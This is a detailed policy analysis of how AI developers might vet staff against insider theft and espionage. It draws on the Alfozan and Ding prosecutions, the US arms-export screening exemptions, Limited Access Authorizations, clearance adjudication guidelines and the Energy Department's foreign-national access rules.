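Prosecutors charged Alfozan with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They then made broader allegations in an 18 October memorandum opposing his release, which CBS News described in *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. They said he had often exchanged WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to come home and join a new AI initiative. Alfozan allegedly agreed, but said he would not leave until his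 OpenAI stock vested. He, his wife and their baby held one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October.

UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which relays a Fortune article, adds that investigators reported that Alfozan had accessed a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs". He also allegedly asked an internal OpenAI tool about the company's meetings with a Saudi ministry and with HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state AI company.

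Much of this also fits a well-paid engineer considering a job back home. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that, according to his lawyers, his wife left because her permission to stay was running out, and he had been about to start parental leave. Job talks with a Saudi royal are legal. The recorder is much harder to explain innocently, but it does not show who, if anyone, he was recording for.

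Judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail on 19 October. The Saudi consulate had offered to cover the whole bond, and Tse asked, "Is he risking anything?" In November prosecutors reported finding hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September. According to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, they said he had made transcripts with AI and uploaded some of the recordings to Dropbox. If prosecutors are right, he had been recording for weeks before he installed the device that OpenAI quickly found.

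Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that prosecutors told the court in November they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes a filing in which they also argued that their investigation was not complete. On 24 November Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". At the same hearing a prosecutor said that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, although his lawyers plan to ask for more time.

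### What OpenAI could have known, and when

An ordinary background check in 2025 would probably have cleared Alfozan. He had no criminal record, and his lawyers said he had lived in the United States for 15 years. According to The National's *Prosecutors call Saudi suspect and ex-OpenAI worker Abdulrahman Alfozan 'an ongoing danger'* (2026), his LinkedIn profile lists degrees from MIT and Berkeley and internships at Meta, Microsoft and SAP. An employer could have verified at least as much about him as about most American applicants.

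Unlike in Ding's case, a longer questionnaire might have turned up something about Alfozan. Prosecutors date his messages with the Saudi royal from 2025, so some may have come before he joined OpenAI in July. OpenAI could have asked about close contact with foreign officials, as the forms for government clearances do. But only Alfozan could have told the company about private WhatsApp messages, and a truthful answer would have described a Saudi citizen who knew a prominent Saudi. His lawyers said he had made 20 trips to Saudi Arabia in five years, Metz and Mekelburg report. That is one every three months, which is frequent but not strange for someone with family there.

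The more specific signs appeared at work. According to the FBI complaint, for about a month until 16 September he used an AI assistant to look up the calendars and equipment of meeting rooms. Employees do this every day, but it looks suspicious when the same employee keeps appearing near an executive room he has no authority to use. To notice the pattern, someone has to compare the search logs with the camera footage. Prosecutors say he used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build the recorder, so OpenAI could not have seen that part of the preparation.

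A developer that vets staff according to their computer access would miss the risk of eavesdropping. Just Security's scheme reserves its lightest checks for engineers who can access neither raw weights nor unreleased models, but such an engineer can still plant a recorder in a room where other people discuss both. Conference rooms need their own protection, including regular searches for devices, whoever works in the building.

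### Both men were US persons

Alfozan had been a lawful permanent resident since September 2020, almost five years before OpenAI hired him, so he was a US person under the export rules. A restriction on foreign persons would not have covered him. If OpenAI had received the letter that Anthropic received in June, and Mayer Brown's reading of it is correct, Alfozan could have kept working with the models, while a newly arrived Canadian colleague would have had to stop.

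The same is true of Ding, who became a permanent resident in 2021. A foreign-person rule would presumably have applied to him for his first two years at Google, when he is not known to have taken anything, and stopped applying before his first upload.

A rule that applied only to non-citizens would have covered both men. It might not have covered Alfozan for long, since he had applied for citizenship and his lawyers said he would soon obtain it. To reliably cover people like him, a developer would also have to consider birthplace or former nationality. That would affect many American citizens and raise the question of whether such screening is lawful.

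### The case for treating nationality as a warning

Those who favour such rules can point out that both men had offers from the countries they came from. A foreign government that wants a source inside an American company has an advantage in recruiting its own citizens, because it shares their language, may know their families, and can offer a senior post or appeal to patriotism. Alfozan's royal correspondent allegedly told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, an appeal that would have been pointless with an American engineer who had no ties to the country.

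Governments can also threaten employees. An engineer who would refuse any bribe might comply if police in her home country questioned her father or had her brother fired. Neither case contains evidence of such pressure, but an employee under threat has strong reasons to hide it, so her employer might never find out.

Some governments have laws to the same effect. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The law's power over a Chinese engineer in California is debatable, but it matters more if she travels home or has relatives in China. Governments can also put pressure on someone's family without such a law.

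A thief who can settle in another country is also harder to punish. Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing, and Alfozan's family had tickets to Saudi Arabia dated three days after his arrest. The United States has no extradition treaty with either country. Prosecutors can deter an employee who expects to stay in California much better than one who can leave before anyone notices the theft. This is perhaps the most practical argument for taking foreign ties into account, because it applies even to employees no government has recruited.

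Amy Kremer chairs Humans First, a group that campaigns for democratic oversight of AI. Mint reports that she spoke to Fox News Digital about weak federal oversight and foreign nationals at AI companies, and called the situation a national security threat. "You don't have to steal an entire AI model to get information," she said, because an outsider can learn a lot from what a company is working on and who its partners are. Both cases support her on that point. But an American employee can also pass on such information, so her point does not by itself show that foreign staff are the greater danger.

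### How much two prosecutions can prove

Testing whether nationality predicts theft requires knowing how many thieves, and how many employees with similar access, there are in each group. The prosecutions identify only some of the thieves and don't show how many employees had similar access. The Carnegie Endowment found that about 65 percent of leading AI researchers working in the United States had come from other countries. If roughly the same share of insiders with valuable secrets came from abroad, and nationality made no difference to theft, two randomly chosen cases would both involve someone from abroad about 40 percent of the time. The share also depends on how researchers are classified. MacroPolo's study used the country of their first degree, which would count Alfozan as American because he graduated from MIT.

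A count of everyone charged with economic espionage would overrepresent foreigners, because the offence requires an intention to benefit a foreign government. An American who steals for an American competitor cannot commit it. A count of trade-secret theft charges would be fairer, but it would miss cases because many companies would rather sue a former employee, or let him go quietly, than call the FBI.

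Investigators also find more of what they look for. When FBI director Kash Patel announced Alfozan's arrest, he called protecting American AI one of the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities," and agents with that priority will look hard at employees with foreign ties. The court record could therefore exaggerate the danger these employees pose. It could also understate the danger, because the most successful foreign thieves may never appear in court. Ding promoted his company at an investor conference, and a recruit with professional handlers would be more careful.

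The official announcements overstated what prosecutors could prove. In January the Department of Justice said that Ding had stolen secrets for the benefit of China, but in August the judge found that the evidence did not support this claim for the period of the thefts. In October officials spoke of foreign threats in Alfozan's case, but in November prosecutors said they had no evidence of espionage. A researcher who counted cases from press releases would therefore record two foreign spies, although the courts have so far found only that Ding stole secrets.

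Citizens also betray secrets, including some who passed far stricter checks than any AI company uses. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI were born in the United States, held clearances and spied for Moscow for years. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union secrets of the atomic bomb, had become a British citizen. A developer that relaxes its checks on citizens because it has excluded non-citizens would leave itself open to people like these.

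Even if foreign staff were more likely to steal, nationality would be a poor guide to whether any one person would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three in a thousand non-citizens would take secrets, compared with one in a thousand citizens. A developer that turned away all non-citizens would lose 997 honest people for every three thieves it kept out, and it would still have thieves among its citizens. Some of the people it turned away would go to work for its rivals.

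A narrower ban is easier to defend. A developer could bar foreign staff only from raw weights and employ them everywhere else. It would lose little talent and guard against a theft that can't be undone. But the same reasoning supports letting almost no one copy the weights, whatever their citizenship, and a developer that achieved this would gain less from a ban. The ban also would not have stopped Ding, who took design documents, or the person who put a recorder behind OpenAI's television.

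## The arms-export rule that accepts screening in place of nationality

Arms manufacturers had to choose between excluding and screening foreign staff long before AI developers did. Since 2011, section 126.18 of the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) has let some foreign companies share American military technology with employees of other nationalities after checking those employees' ties to certain countries. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers ITAR, which covers weapons and "technical data", such as the drawings and instructions needed to build or maintain them.

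### The problem for foreign arms companies

Suppose an American manufacturer has a licence to send radar drawings to a company in Bristol, where one engineer is Australian and another holds both British and Indian citizenship. Before 2011, the licence did not automatically cover either engineer. ITAR treats showing them the drawings as a "deemed reexport", a further export from Britain to Australia or India. The company therefore had to track its staff by nationality and sometimes by birthplace, and get separate approval for some of them.

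Treating employees this way could break the law in the company's own country. Thirty-two parties commented on the State Department's proposed change, according to the department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011), the notice that announced the final rule. Most were unhappy with the existing policy and complained of paperwork and conflicts with foreign human rights laws. One commenter thought the burden was exaggerated, but six others disagreed, including a group representing 21 nations.

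Another commenter wanted to keep the nationality test and cited Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia, three engineers prosecuted over military technology passed to China. The State Department replied that the change would not have affected their cases, because all three were naturalised US citizens, and that all three would have failed the new screening. The second claim relies on hindsight, because investigators had examined the men's lives by then, while an employer with a questionnaire might have learned only what the men chose to disclose.

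### Two ways to approve an employee

The exemption is open only to a foreign company, government body or international organisation that already has US permission to receive the technology and has effective procedures to keep it from reaching anyone else. The recipient can then approve an employee of another nationality without asking DDTC, in either of two ways.

One way is to rely on a security clearance from the government of the country where the company operates. Any level of clearance is enough, according to DDTC's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

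The other way is for the company to screen the employee itself and have the employee sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company must look for "substantive contacts" with countries to which the United States restricts arms exports, including China. The current text, in eCFR's *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, counts the following:

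- regular travel to such a country
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals
- continued demonstrated allegiance to it
- business relationships with people from it
- a residence there
- a salary or other continuing payment from it
- any other act that indicates a risk of diversion to someone without permission

Under section 126.18, nationality does not by itself bar anyone from access. But if an employee has substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, the company must presume a risk of diversion unless DDTC decides otherwise, even if its managers trust her.

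The company decides whether a contact is substantive. DDTC calls this a discretionary standard and wants companies to ask for its opinion only as a last resort. The State Department wrote in 2011 that it did not intend to deny access over family contact that poses no risk of diversion, although contact with "nationals" literally includes an engineer's weekly call to her mother in Shanghai. It also did not want companies to disqualify people automatically for travelling. Employees must disclose their trips in full, and the company assesses each case. Contact with a restricted government's officials or agents calls for closer scrutiny, even if the official is a relative.

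Companies therefore have a lot of room for judgement. They have a reason to consider a contact harmless if they are short of radar engineers, and to turn away anybody with family in China if they fear American penalties.

The company must keep a written security plan that includes its screening procedures, and keep the screening records for five years. It must give DDTC the plan and the records if DDTC requests them for law-enforcement purposes. Several commenters worried that this would conflict with privacy laws. The State Department answered that the records were for government use and compared the arrangement to law-enforcement agencies sharing information with each other. An employee in London may still object that an American agency can obtain her employer's notes on her travel and relatives.

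### Whom the rule covers, and where

The exemption applies only to unclassified technology covered by the company's existing permission, and the employee must receive it in the country where the company operates. The company has to screen only staff who need access and have no clearance from the host government.

Most contractors do not qualify. The State Department reasoned that companies scrutinise regular employees more closely and bear more legal responsibility for those employees' actions. It made an exception for contractors who work full-time, long-term and exclusively for the company, under its direction and after signing a non-disclosure agreement. It also declined to extend the rule to universities.

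A separate paragraph of section 126.18 requires no check for substantive contacts for employees who are nationals *only* of NATO or European Union countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. They must be regular employees and work within those countries or the United States. They must also sign a non-disclosure agreement, unless their employer is already party to a suitable agreement with the American exporter. Under the rule's text, the two screening routes are for companies whose domestic law prevents them from using this exemption. But DDTC told companies in 2011, when the exemption had a different section number, that they could screen all their dual-national and third-country staff if they preferred.

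Nationality therefore still determines who gets screened. If an engineer has only ever held Canadian citizenship, a company in London can give him ITAR data without asking whether he spends half the year running a business in Shenzhen. A colleague with a Chinese passport has to account for her contacts even if she has not visited China in twenty years.

### The parallel rule for civilian technology

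The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations contain a similar provision, section 734.20. The department's export bureau, BIS, first published it as guidance in 2013 and added it to the regulations in 2016, according to BIS's *Deemed Reexport Guidance*. As under ITAR, the company abroad must already be entitled to receive the technology.

BIS's *§ 734.20 Activities that are not deemed reexports* sets out three ways for the company to release the technology to an employee from a third country. The simplest allows the release if the regulations would let an American exporter send the technology to the employee's country without a licence. The company needs to know only her most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Section 126.18 has no close counterpart to this option.

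The company can also release technology to a regular employee who is a national only of countries in Country Group A:5, a list of American partners. For other regular employees, it can use a host-government clearance or its own screening. The list of substantive contacts is almost word for word the one in ITAR, but it applies to a different list of restricted countries, which also includes China. As under ITAR, such contacts create a presumption of risk.

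There are small differences. The company must keep its screening records for five years or for as long as the employee works there, whichever is longer. It may also release the technology to her inside the United States, which helps if she visits the parent company in California.

### A Canadian engineer in London

Suppose an engineer grew up in Chengdu as a Chinese citizen, moved to Toronto, became a Canadian citizen and gave up her Chinese citizenship. The British subsidiary of an American AI developer hires her in London. The subsidiary already has permission to receive files from California, some controlled under Commerce Department rules and some under ITAR.

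The example involves files because it is unsettled whether using a model remotely is an export, as Lawfare notes. It also matters that the subsidiary employs her, because Section 126.18 applies to foreign organisations. If the American parent employed her directly and posted her to London, the exemption might not cover her.

Her former Chinese citizenship does not count for the files the Commerce Department controls. Under BIS's *Part 734*, a release outside the United States is a reexport to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, which in her case is Canada. If the files can go to Canada without a licence, the subsidiary can give them to her. It only has to establish that her Canadian passport is real and that she has not since become a permanent resident of another country.

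BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, written before 2013, describe one exception. If a person's status is uncertain, for instance because of signs that they are involved with a prohibited organisation, the employer should ask BIS, which will look at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties to decide which country counts.

For the ITAR files, her past citizenship does count. *22 C.F.R. § 120.51* treats a release abroad as a reexport to every country where the person "has held or holds citizenship or holds permanent residency". Showing her a file therefore counts as sending it to Canada and to China. The State Department has a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals, so an individual application for her would probably fail.

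A cautious employer would screen her rather than rely on the exemption for allied nationals. She might qualify for the exemption because her only citizenship is now Canadian, but DDTC wrote in 2011 that country of birth still mattered under an earlier version of it.

An employer that skipped the screening because of a comment in the 2011 notice would be taking a legal risk. In that comment, the State Department agreed that citizens who had given up a former citizenship "would not require screening", but it was answering a question about citizens and permanent residents of the country where the company is located, and she is a Canadian in Britain. The department also adopted the wording about citizenship a person "has held" five years after the notice.

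| | Commerce Department files | ITAR files |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that count for her | Canada | Canada and China |
| What the subsidiary must establish | Her latest citizenship or permanent residency, and whether the files can go to that country without a licence | That she has a British clearance, or that she has no substantive contacts with restricted countries |
| Effect of regular business trips to China | None, unless they put her status in doubt | A presumed risk of diversion, unless DDTC decides otherwise |

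To screen her for the ITAR files, the subsidiary would ask how often she goes to China, whom she meets there, and whether she still has a flat in Chengdu, does business with anyone in China, or receives money from a former employer or a government talent programme. It should also ask whether any relative she is in touch with works for the state. A bank statement or tax return could support some of her answers, but for others the subsidiary would have little beyond her word. Section 126.18 does not specify how to verify her answers, so one company could comply with a signed form and another with a long interview and a search of Chinese company registers.

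In Britain, the subsidiary might not have to ask any of these questions. In an August 2011 diplomatic note, the State Department (2011) accepted the UK's Baseline Personnel Security Standard as meeting section 126.18's screening requirement. The standard is the basic check that the British government requires for its own staff and for contractors who handle sensitive information. According to the note, it covers nationality and immigration status, criminal records, attempts to get hired for commercial or personal gain, and other signs of whether someone is suitable. The note does not list travel to China or contacts there. *Exporting military goods to the United States*, British guidance that the government has since withdrawn as out of date, told companies that did not use the standard to find a suitable alternative.

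The State Department declared the two checks equivalent, although they appear to cover different things. It had reasons to trust the British system as a whole, and the note provided for sharing information in investigations. But a developer in London that adopted the Baseline standard could satisfy the American rule and still know nothing about its engineer's ties to China.

### What a technology control plan contains

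A company that employs foreign staff inside the United States cannot use either exemption. It has to rely on licences and a technology control plan. BIS lists six elements that it looks for in a plan:

- a commitment by management to comply with export rules
- physical security, such as locked rooms for controlled work
- information security, such as limits on who can open which files
- procedures for screening personnel
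- training
- a programme of self-evaluation, in which the company checks whether it is following its own plan

At an AI developer, physical security might mean keeping visitors out of the room where a team tests a model's knowledge of nerve agents. Information security might mean letting an engineer's account query that model but not copy its weights. A good plan applies such restrictions only to controlled work, so most foreign employees rarely notice them.

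The licence application must include facts that the nationality rule leaves out. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) require the employee's résumé to list her place of birth and any other citizenships or permanent residencies she holds. It must also cover her education, jobs, research and military service, and explain any gaps. An engineer whom the deemed-export rule treats as Canadian may therefore have to describe her Iranian military service.

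The bureau's policy is to approve an application if it finds no unacceptable risk of diversion and the employer accepts the conditions. The employee must promise in writing not to pass the technology on without permission. The standard conditions require the employer to report each year whether her immigration or employment status has changed. They don't require reports on new business interests or long trips abroad. If she gets a green card, the employer no longer needs the licence and the yearly reports end.

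### Adapting these plans to AI developers

Just Security's July 2026 vetting scheme combines technology control plans with the substantive-contacts test from section 126.18. It sets access tiers the way the government grades posts, by the damage their holders could do. Employees who query unreleased models, or test them for dangerous abilities, would go through the substantive-contacts test. Those who could move raw weights would face stricter checks based on the criteria for government clearances. The draft SL5 security standard for AI also grades its checks by access. California's background-check law complicates any scheme that relies on outside investigators.

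The scheme is mainly about what models produce. An earlier Just Security article, *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on public models from four leading American developers. The institute worked with an expert who had previously analysed for DDTC whether items fell under ITAR. Each model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category of weapons. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to get around the safeguards.

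The tests were a proof of concept. Nobody checked the answers by building anything, and the institute did not disclose the weapons categories, so outsiders cannot repeat them. But if a public model can produce controlled data in reply to a simple question, an employee testing a more capable internal model could well receive more of it.

This is why a developer would log both prompts and responses. According to Just Security, the logs deter misuse, help a developer detect violations, and provide the records it needs to report them voluntarily. But a log that records a controlled answer contains controlled data, so the developer must restrict who can read it. Logging also does not prevent a release, because the employee has already read the answer by the time a reviewer finds it. Deciding whether an answer is controlled can take an expert hours, so the developer can examine only a small share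 of the logs closely. Someone who has copied the weights can also run the model elsewhere without leaving any entries in the logs.

Some roles may still need individual licences, and the wait for a decision could take up much of a short testing period before a model's release. According to Just Security, a good plan would probably limit this delay to a small number of roles.

Developers are unlikely to get licences to share ITAR data with Chinese nationals, because the policy is to deny them. A developer also cannot always know in advance whether a model's answer will fall under ITAR or under the Commerce Department's more flexible rules. Just Security therefore suggests that developers may have to exclude some employees from work designed to elicit information about weapons, such as certain chemical and biological evaluations. Those employees could still use the models for other work.

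This is much narrower than barring foreign staff from frontier models, and few people run such evaluations. But it reintroduces the nationality test that the scheme otherwise tries to replace. A Chinese citizen in San Francisco with no remaining ties to China would be excluded because of her citizenship. The exclusion may also cover more people than the phrase "Chinese nationals" suggests. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that inside the United States, too, ITAR counts every citizenship a foreign person has ever held. The Canadian engineer from the London example would therefore face the same obstacle if she moved to San Francisco on a temporary visa, until she got a green card.

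### How far the analogy holds

An AI developer can use section 126.18 as a tested list of screening questions, but the section doesn't permit it to share controlled data with its foreign staff in California. American law can therefore be stricter at home than abroad. An authorised company in London could, in principle, show ITAR data to a Chinese citizen who had no substantive contacts, after screening her. A developer in San Francisco that screened her just as carefully would need a licence to do the same, and the State Department's policy is to deny it.

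The foreign company also needs an authorisation before it screens anyone. The authorisation covers the particular technology and its use, and the company's screening fits within those limits. Usually, no agency has reviewed an AI developer's unclassified weights in this way or decided which of its offices should have them. A developer that adopted only the screening step would have to make those decisions itself.

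It is also unclear how much the rule proves about security. The commenters who welcomed it mostly wanted relief from paperwork and from conflicts with human rights laws. The State Department believed the contacts test would catch people like Chi Mak, but it also had to accommodate allies. Its decision shows that a government can accept the risk that remains after screening for unclassified military data. An AI developer cannot take back model weights once someone has copied them, so it might reasonably want a stricter test.

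The list of countries is another weakness. The contacts test covers Ding's dealings with China, but it would not have counted Alfozan's alleged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, because Saudi Arabia, a large buyer of American weapons, is not on the restricted list. A developer would do better to ask every employee with access to its weights, including citizens, about close ties to *any* foreign government or rival company. That would also cover the Canadian with the business in Shenzhen and the American with a quiet consulting contract.

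An AI developer would also have to repeat the screening. Section 126.18 requires a company to screen an employee before she receives the technology but sets no date for screening her again. Screening Ding when Google hired him could not have revealed a job offer he received three years later.

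## How the US government clears non-citizens for its own work

The arms-export rule lets a foreign company decide how to verify what an employee says about her ties abroad. When the US government needs foreign experts for its own work, its officials do the verifying. For classified work, they can grant a non-citizen a Limited Access Authorization (LAA), a narrow permission short of a clearance. The Department of Energy, whose 17 national laboratories include the three nuclear weapons laboratories, has a separate approval system for foreigners who do unclassified but sensitive research. Model weights are also unclassified, but a leak could do damage comparable to a leak of classified files.

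### The Limited Access Authorization

A company with a classified contract must make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that might require classified access. Section 117.10 of the government's industrial security rule (eCFR) allows an exception, called a limited access authorization (LAA), if the person has "unique or unusual skills or expertise" that a specific contract urgently needs, no citizen who holds or could get a clearance is readily available, and a senior official at the contracting agency approves. An AI developer therefore could not get an LAA or a clearance for an engineer who works only on its commercial weights.

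If a shipbuilder with a Navy contract wants a Norwegian sonar specialist to see classified files, it would follow *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, guidance from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles these requests. Before applying, the company needs either a written decision that the government may disclose the files or an export licence from the State Department. It then submits a form endorsed by the official responsible for the contract, along with the specialist's passport and the certificate of any Norwegian clearance she holds. It must also supply an approved technology control plan before she gets access.

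DCSA requires a "Tier 5" investigation, the kind citizens undergo for Top Secret, although an LAA goes no higher than Secret. If the specialist has lived outside the United States in the past ten years, she may have to fill in separate security forms for the countries concerned. She also can't start work until the result arrives, because section 117.10 doesn't allow non-citizens the temporary permission that often lets citizens start while investigators finish.

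The specialist can see only information that American officials have decided they could release to Norway. If the screening fails and she passes files to her own government, this restriction limits the harm, because Norway gets only what the United States was willing to share. The restriction helps less if she sells the files to someone else. An LAA also excludes nuclear weapons data, intelligence, material on secure communications, and information that other governments have given the United States in confidence.

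The release test also screens out many of the people who would be hardest to investigate. American officials are unlikely to release sonar secrets to Russia, so a Russian sonar specialist would probably fail the test before anyone had to check his records in Russia. Gaps in the record matter more for someone like a Norwegian who could pass the test but spent eight years working in Moscow.

For such cases, a Defense Department checklist republished by STIG Viewer (2026) provides for a polygraph examination to supplement the incomplete investigation. If geography, politics or the person's health prevents either the full investigation or the polygraph, a senior Pentagon intelligence official must approve the LAA. A polygraph measures breathing, sweating and pulse while a person answers questions, and cannot replace eight years of records. Aldrich Ames passed two polygraphs while he was spying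 for Moscow. Most AI developers could not copy this step, because the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 generally forbids private employers to screen staff with lie detectors.

The specialist still faces restrictions after she gets access. According to another checklist entry on STIG Viewer, she may not move freely through areas that hold classified material, and a cleared US citizen must keep that material under continuous supervision. Her computer account must be limited to what her authorisation covers. DCSA cancels the LAA when the project ends and treats any access beyond its scope as a compromise of classified information. It also bars companies from posting foreign employees abroad on work that involves classified access, so the shipbuilder could not use an LAA to staff an office in Oslo.

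The DCSA guidance does not give the number of LAAs in force, so outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly officials apply section 117.10, which reserves LAAs for "rare circumstances".

### How an adjudicator weighs foreign ties

The Department of Defense directive on disputed contractor clearances counts immigrants who need a Limited Access Authorization as applicants, alongside citizens. An immigrant who is refused one can therefore apparently contest the decision before the same administrative judges as a citizen. Those judges apply the thirteen guidelines in SEAD 4, the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which the Director of National Intelligence published as Security Executive Agent. Adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so an applicant has to satisfy them that access is safe.

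Under Guideline B, which covers foreign influence, contact with a relative, friend or business partner abroad is a concern if it creates a "heightened risk" of pressure, manipulation or exploitation. The adjudicator considers the country as well as the relationship, including whether that country is known to target Americans for sensitive information. For example, an American engineer's weekly calls to her mother, a retired nurse, will get much closer attention if her mother lives in Tianjin than if she lives in Lisbon.

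The engineer with a mother in Tianjin may still get a clearance, because Guideline B lists facts that can reduce the concern. One is that his mother's position makes it unlikely he will have to choose between her interests and those of the United States. This is easier to accept if she is a retired nurse than if she is a serving police official. Another is that he has such "deep and longstanding relationships and loyalties in the United States" that he can be expected to put American interests first. A wife, children and twenty years of work in Ohio would help show such ties. It also counts in his favour if he reports foreign contacts promptly and if any property he owns abroad is too modest for anyone to use it to pressure him.

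The guideline treats time in the country as evidence of loyalty. A recent immigrant may report every contact, and her mother may pose no more risk than the mother of someone who has lived in Ohio for twenty years, but she still cannot show long residence, however trustworthy she is.

Guideline C covers foreign preference, which is conduct that suggests someone favours another country over the United States. Under the 2005 version, exercising a right of foreign citizenship, such as keeping a foreign passport, could disqualify an American. ClearanceJobs (2017) called the revision of this guideline the only major change in SEAD 4. Dual citizenship alone is not disqualifying now, and adjudicators look instead for an actual conflict with American interests or an attempt to hide the foreign tie.

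Two judges denied clearances in 2026 because of foreign influence. Harvey (2026), an administrative judge, found that the applicant had resolved the concerns about foreign preference but not those about foreign influence. Foreman (2026) found no disqualifying foreign preference in the other case. Both applicants had waited more than two years from application to decision.

Other applicants have succeeded. In a Department of Defense (2019) case, the judge granted a clearance despite initial concerns about foreign influence, foreign preference and outside activities. In a Department of Defense (2017) case, an applicant with ties to Afghanistan won access to information that was sensitive rather than classified, which is closer to an AI developer's situation. These cases show that even ties to a country at war need not be decisive, though four contested cases are not enough to estimate how often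 people with foreign ties succeed.

Under SEAD 4, an adjudicator who cannot fully resolve a concern may still grant access with a "condition", such as extra monitoring, restricted access or regular financial statements. This comes close to screening equivalence, because the government accepts that some risk remains after the check and uses another measure to reduce it. A developer could do the same for the engineer with a mother in Tianjin, and write down which concern each measure addresses.

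### What missing records do to the risk

SEAD 4 also has an exception called a "deviation", which lets an adjudicator grant access despite missing information. It applies when the investigation obtained no information about a period of six months or more within the most recent five years it covered, or omitted a whole component such as the financial review. The file then records the gap, so that a later official does not mistake it for a clean history. But the test for missing periods covers only those five years. An engineer who moved to Pittsburgh six years ago, at 24, could have no such gap even if nobody has checked anything she did before the move.

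A hypothetical example shows how much gaps in an applicant's records could matter. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 applicants intend to steal, and a full investigation catches 6 of them, but only 3 when records cover just half of each applicant's life. That leaves 4 in the first group and 7 in the second. To bring the second group down to 4, controls after hiring, such as supervised access or limits on copying, would have to stop 3 of the remaining 7, or 43 percent.

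The result depends on the assumptions, which nobody has measured for AI developers. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Thieves left after a full check | Thieves left after a half-record check | What later controls must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 7 | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| The full check catches 8, the half-record check 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| The full check catches 2, the half-record check 1 | 8 | 9 | 1 of 9 (11%) |
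| Most warning signs are recent, so the half-record check catches 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| The half-record group has twice as many thieves | 4 | 14 | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Five more people in each group turn to theft after hiring | 9 | 12 | 3 of 12 (25%) |

Missing records matter most when background checks with complete records are very good at catching thieves. If those checks catch few thieves, losing half the records changes little. An employer that insists on a complete history is therefore assuming that its investigators are good at using that history to find thieves.

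If both groups have the same proportion of thieves, the total number of thieves doesn't change the share that controls must stop. With 100 thieves in each group instead of 10, controls would have to stop 30 of 70, which is still 43 percent. A difference in proportion between the groups matters a great deal, and the real disagreement between people who distrust foreign staff and people who defend them is over that difference. The Google and OpenAI prosecutions are too few to settle it.

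The last row of the table is probably the most realistic because people change, as the timing of Linwei Ding's thefts at Google suggests. The missing childhood records add less to the total risk when more thefts begin after hiring.

The calculation also assumes that the extra controls apply only to people with missing records. If a developer applied them to everyone and they stopped 43 percent of the remaining thieves, about 2.3 per 10,000 people with full records would get through, and 4 per 10,000 people with missing records. Both risks would be lower but still unequal. Controls that stopped 95 percent would leave 0.2 and 0.35 per 10,000, a difference too small to justify treating the groups differently. Good controls for everyone could therefore make much of the argument about missing records unnecessary.

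Another way to deal with the gap is to wait until a person has lived in the country long enough for investigators to have some local records. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5200.46* (2014), an instruction on staff identity cards, requires a foreigner in the United States to have lived there for at least three years to get an interim card. An AI developer that waited that long would lose many of the people it wanted to hire.

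### How the Energy Department's laboratories approve foreign scientists

The national laboratories work on subjects from particle physics to supercomputing, often with foreign partners. They follow the Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order that replaced a 2021 version on 31 March 2026. It covers permanent residents as well as people on visas, but not Americans with a second citizenship. Ding would have been a US person under the export rules once he had his green card, but a laboratory would still have treated him as a foreign national.

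A request for access must name the information or technology the applicant will use, the area they will enter, the reason for the visit, and the programme it will help. Applicants must list their education and every job since the age of 18, with no gaps in the past ten years. Those from countries in the department's strictest categories complete a supplementary questionnaire instead. Applicants who submit a CV must certify in writing that it is true, and may face prosecution if it is not.

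When a scientist is affiliated with more than one country, the laboratory applies the rules for the most restricted one. It could therefore treat a citizen of both Canada and Iran as Iranian, even if the deemed-export rule treats him as Canadian.

For many applicants, the department runs an "indices check". A legal definition reproduced by CustomsMobile describes it as a review of information from the FBI and the Director of National Intelligence, including any criminal history or evidence of espionage. The result is valid for two years, after which the department's system requests a new check if the scientist still has access. The order recommends applying at least 45 days before the scientist starts.

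An indices check can reveal only what US agencies already know. If an engineer has never come to their attention, the check finds nothing, even if she is a carefully prepared agent. It is much quicker than a clearance investigation because it doesn't require interviews with her former neighbours, but it does not fill the gap in her record.

The department also keeps a list of restricted technologies, called a risk matrix. If a scientist from a "country of risk" wants to work on one of them, the head of the local field office must first agree to consider the request. The laboratory must then explain how the work would benefit the United States, counterintelligence staff do extra vetting, and an under secretary or a designated official decides. A colleague from the same country who works on an unrestricted subject does not need this extra review.

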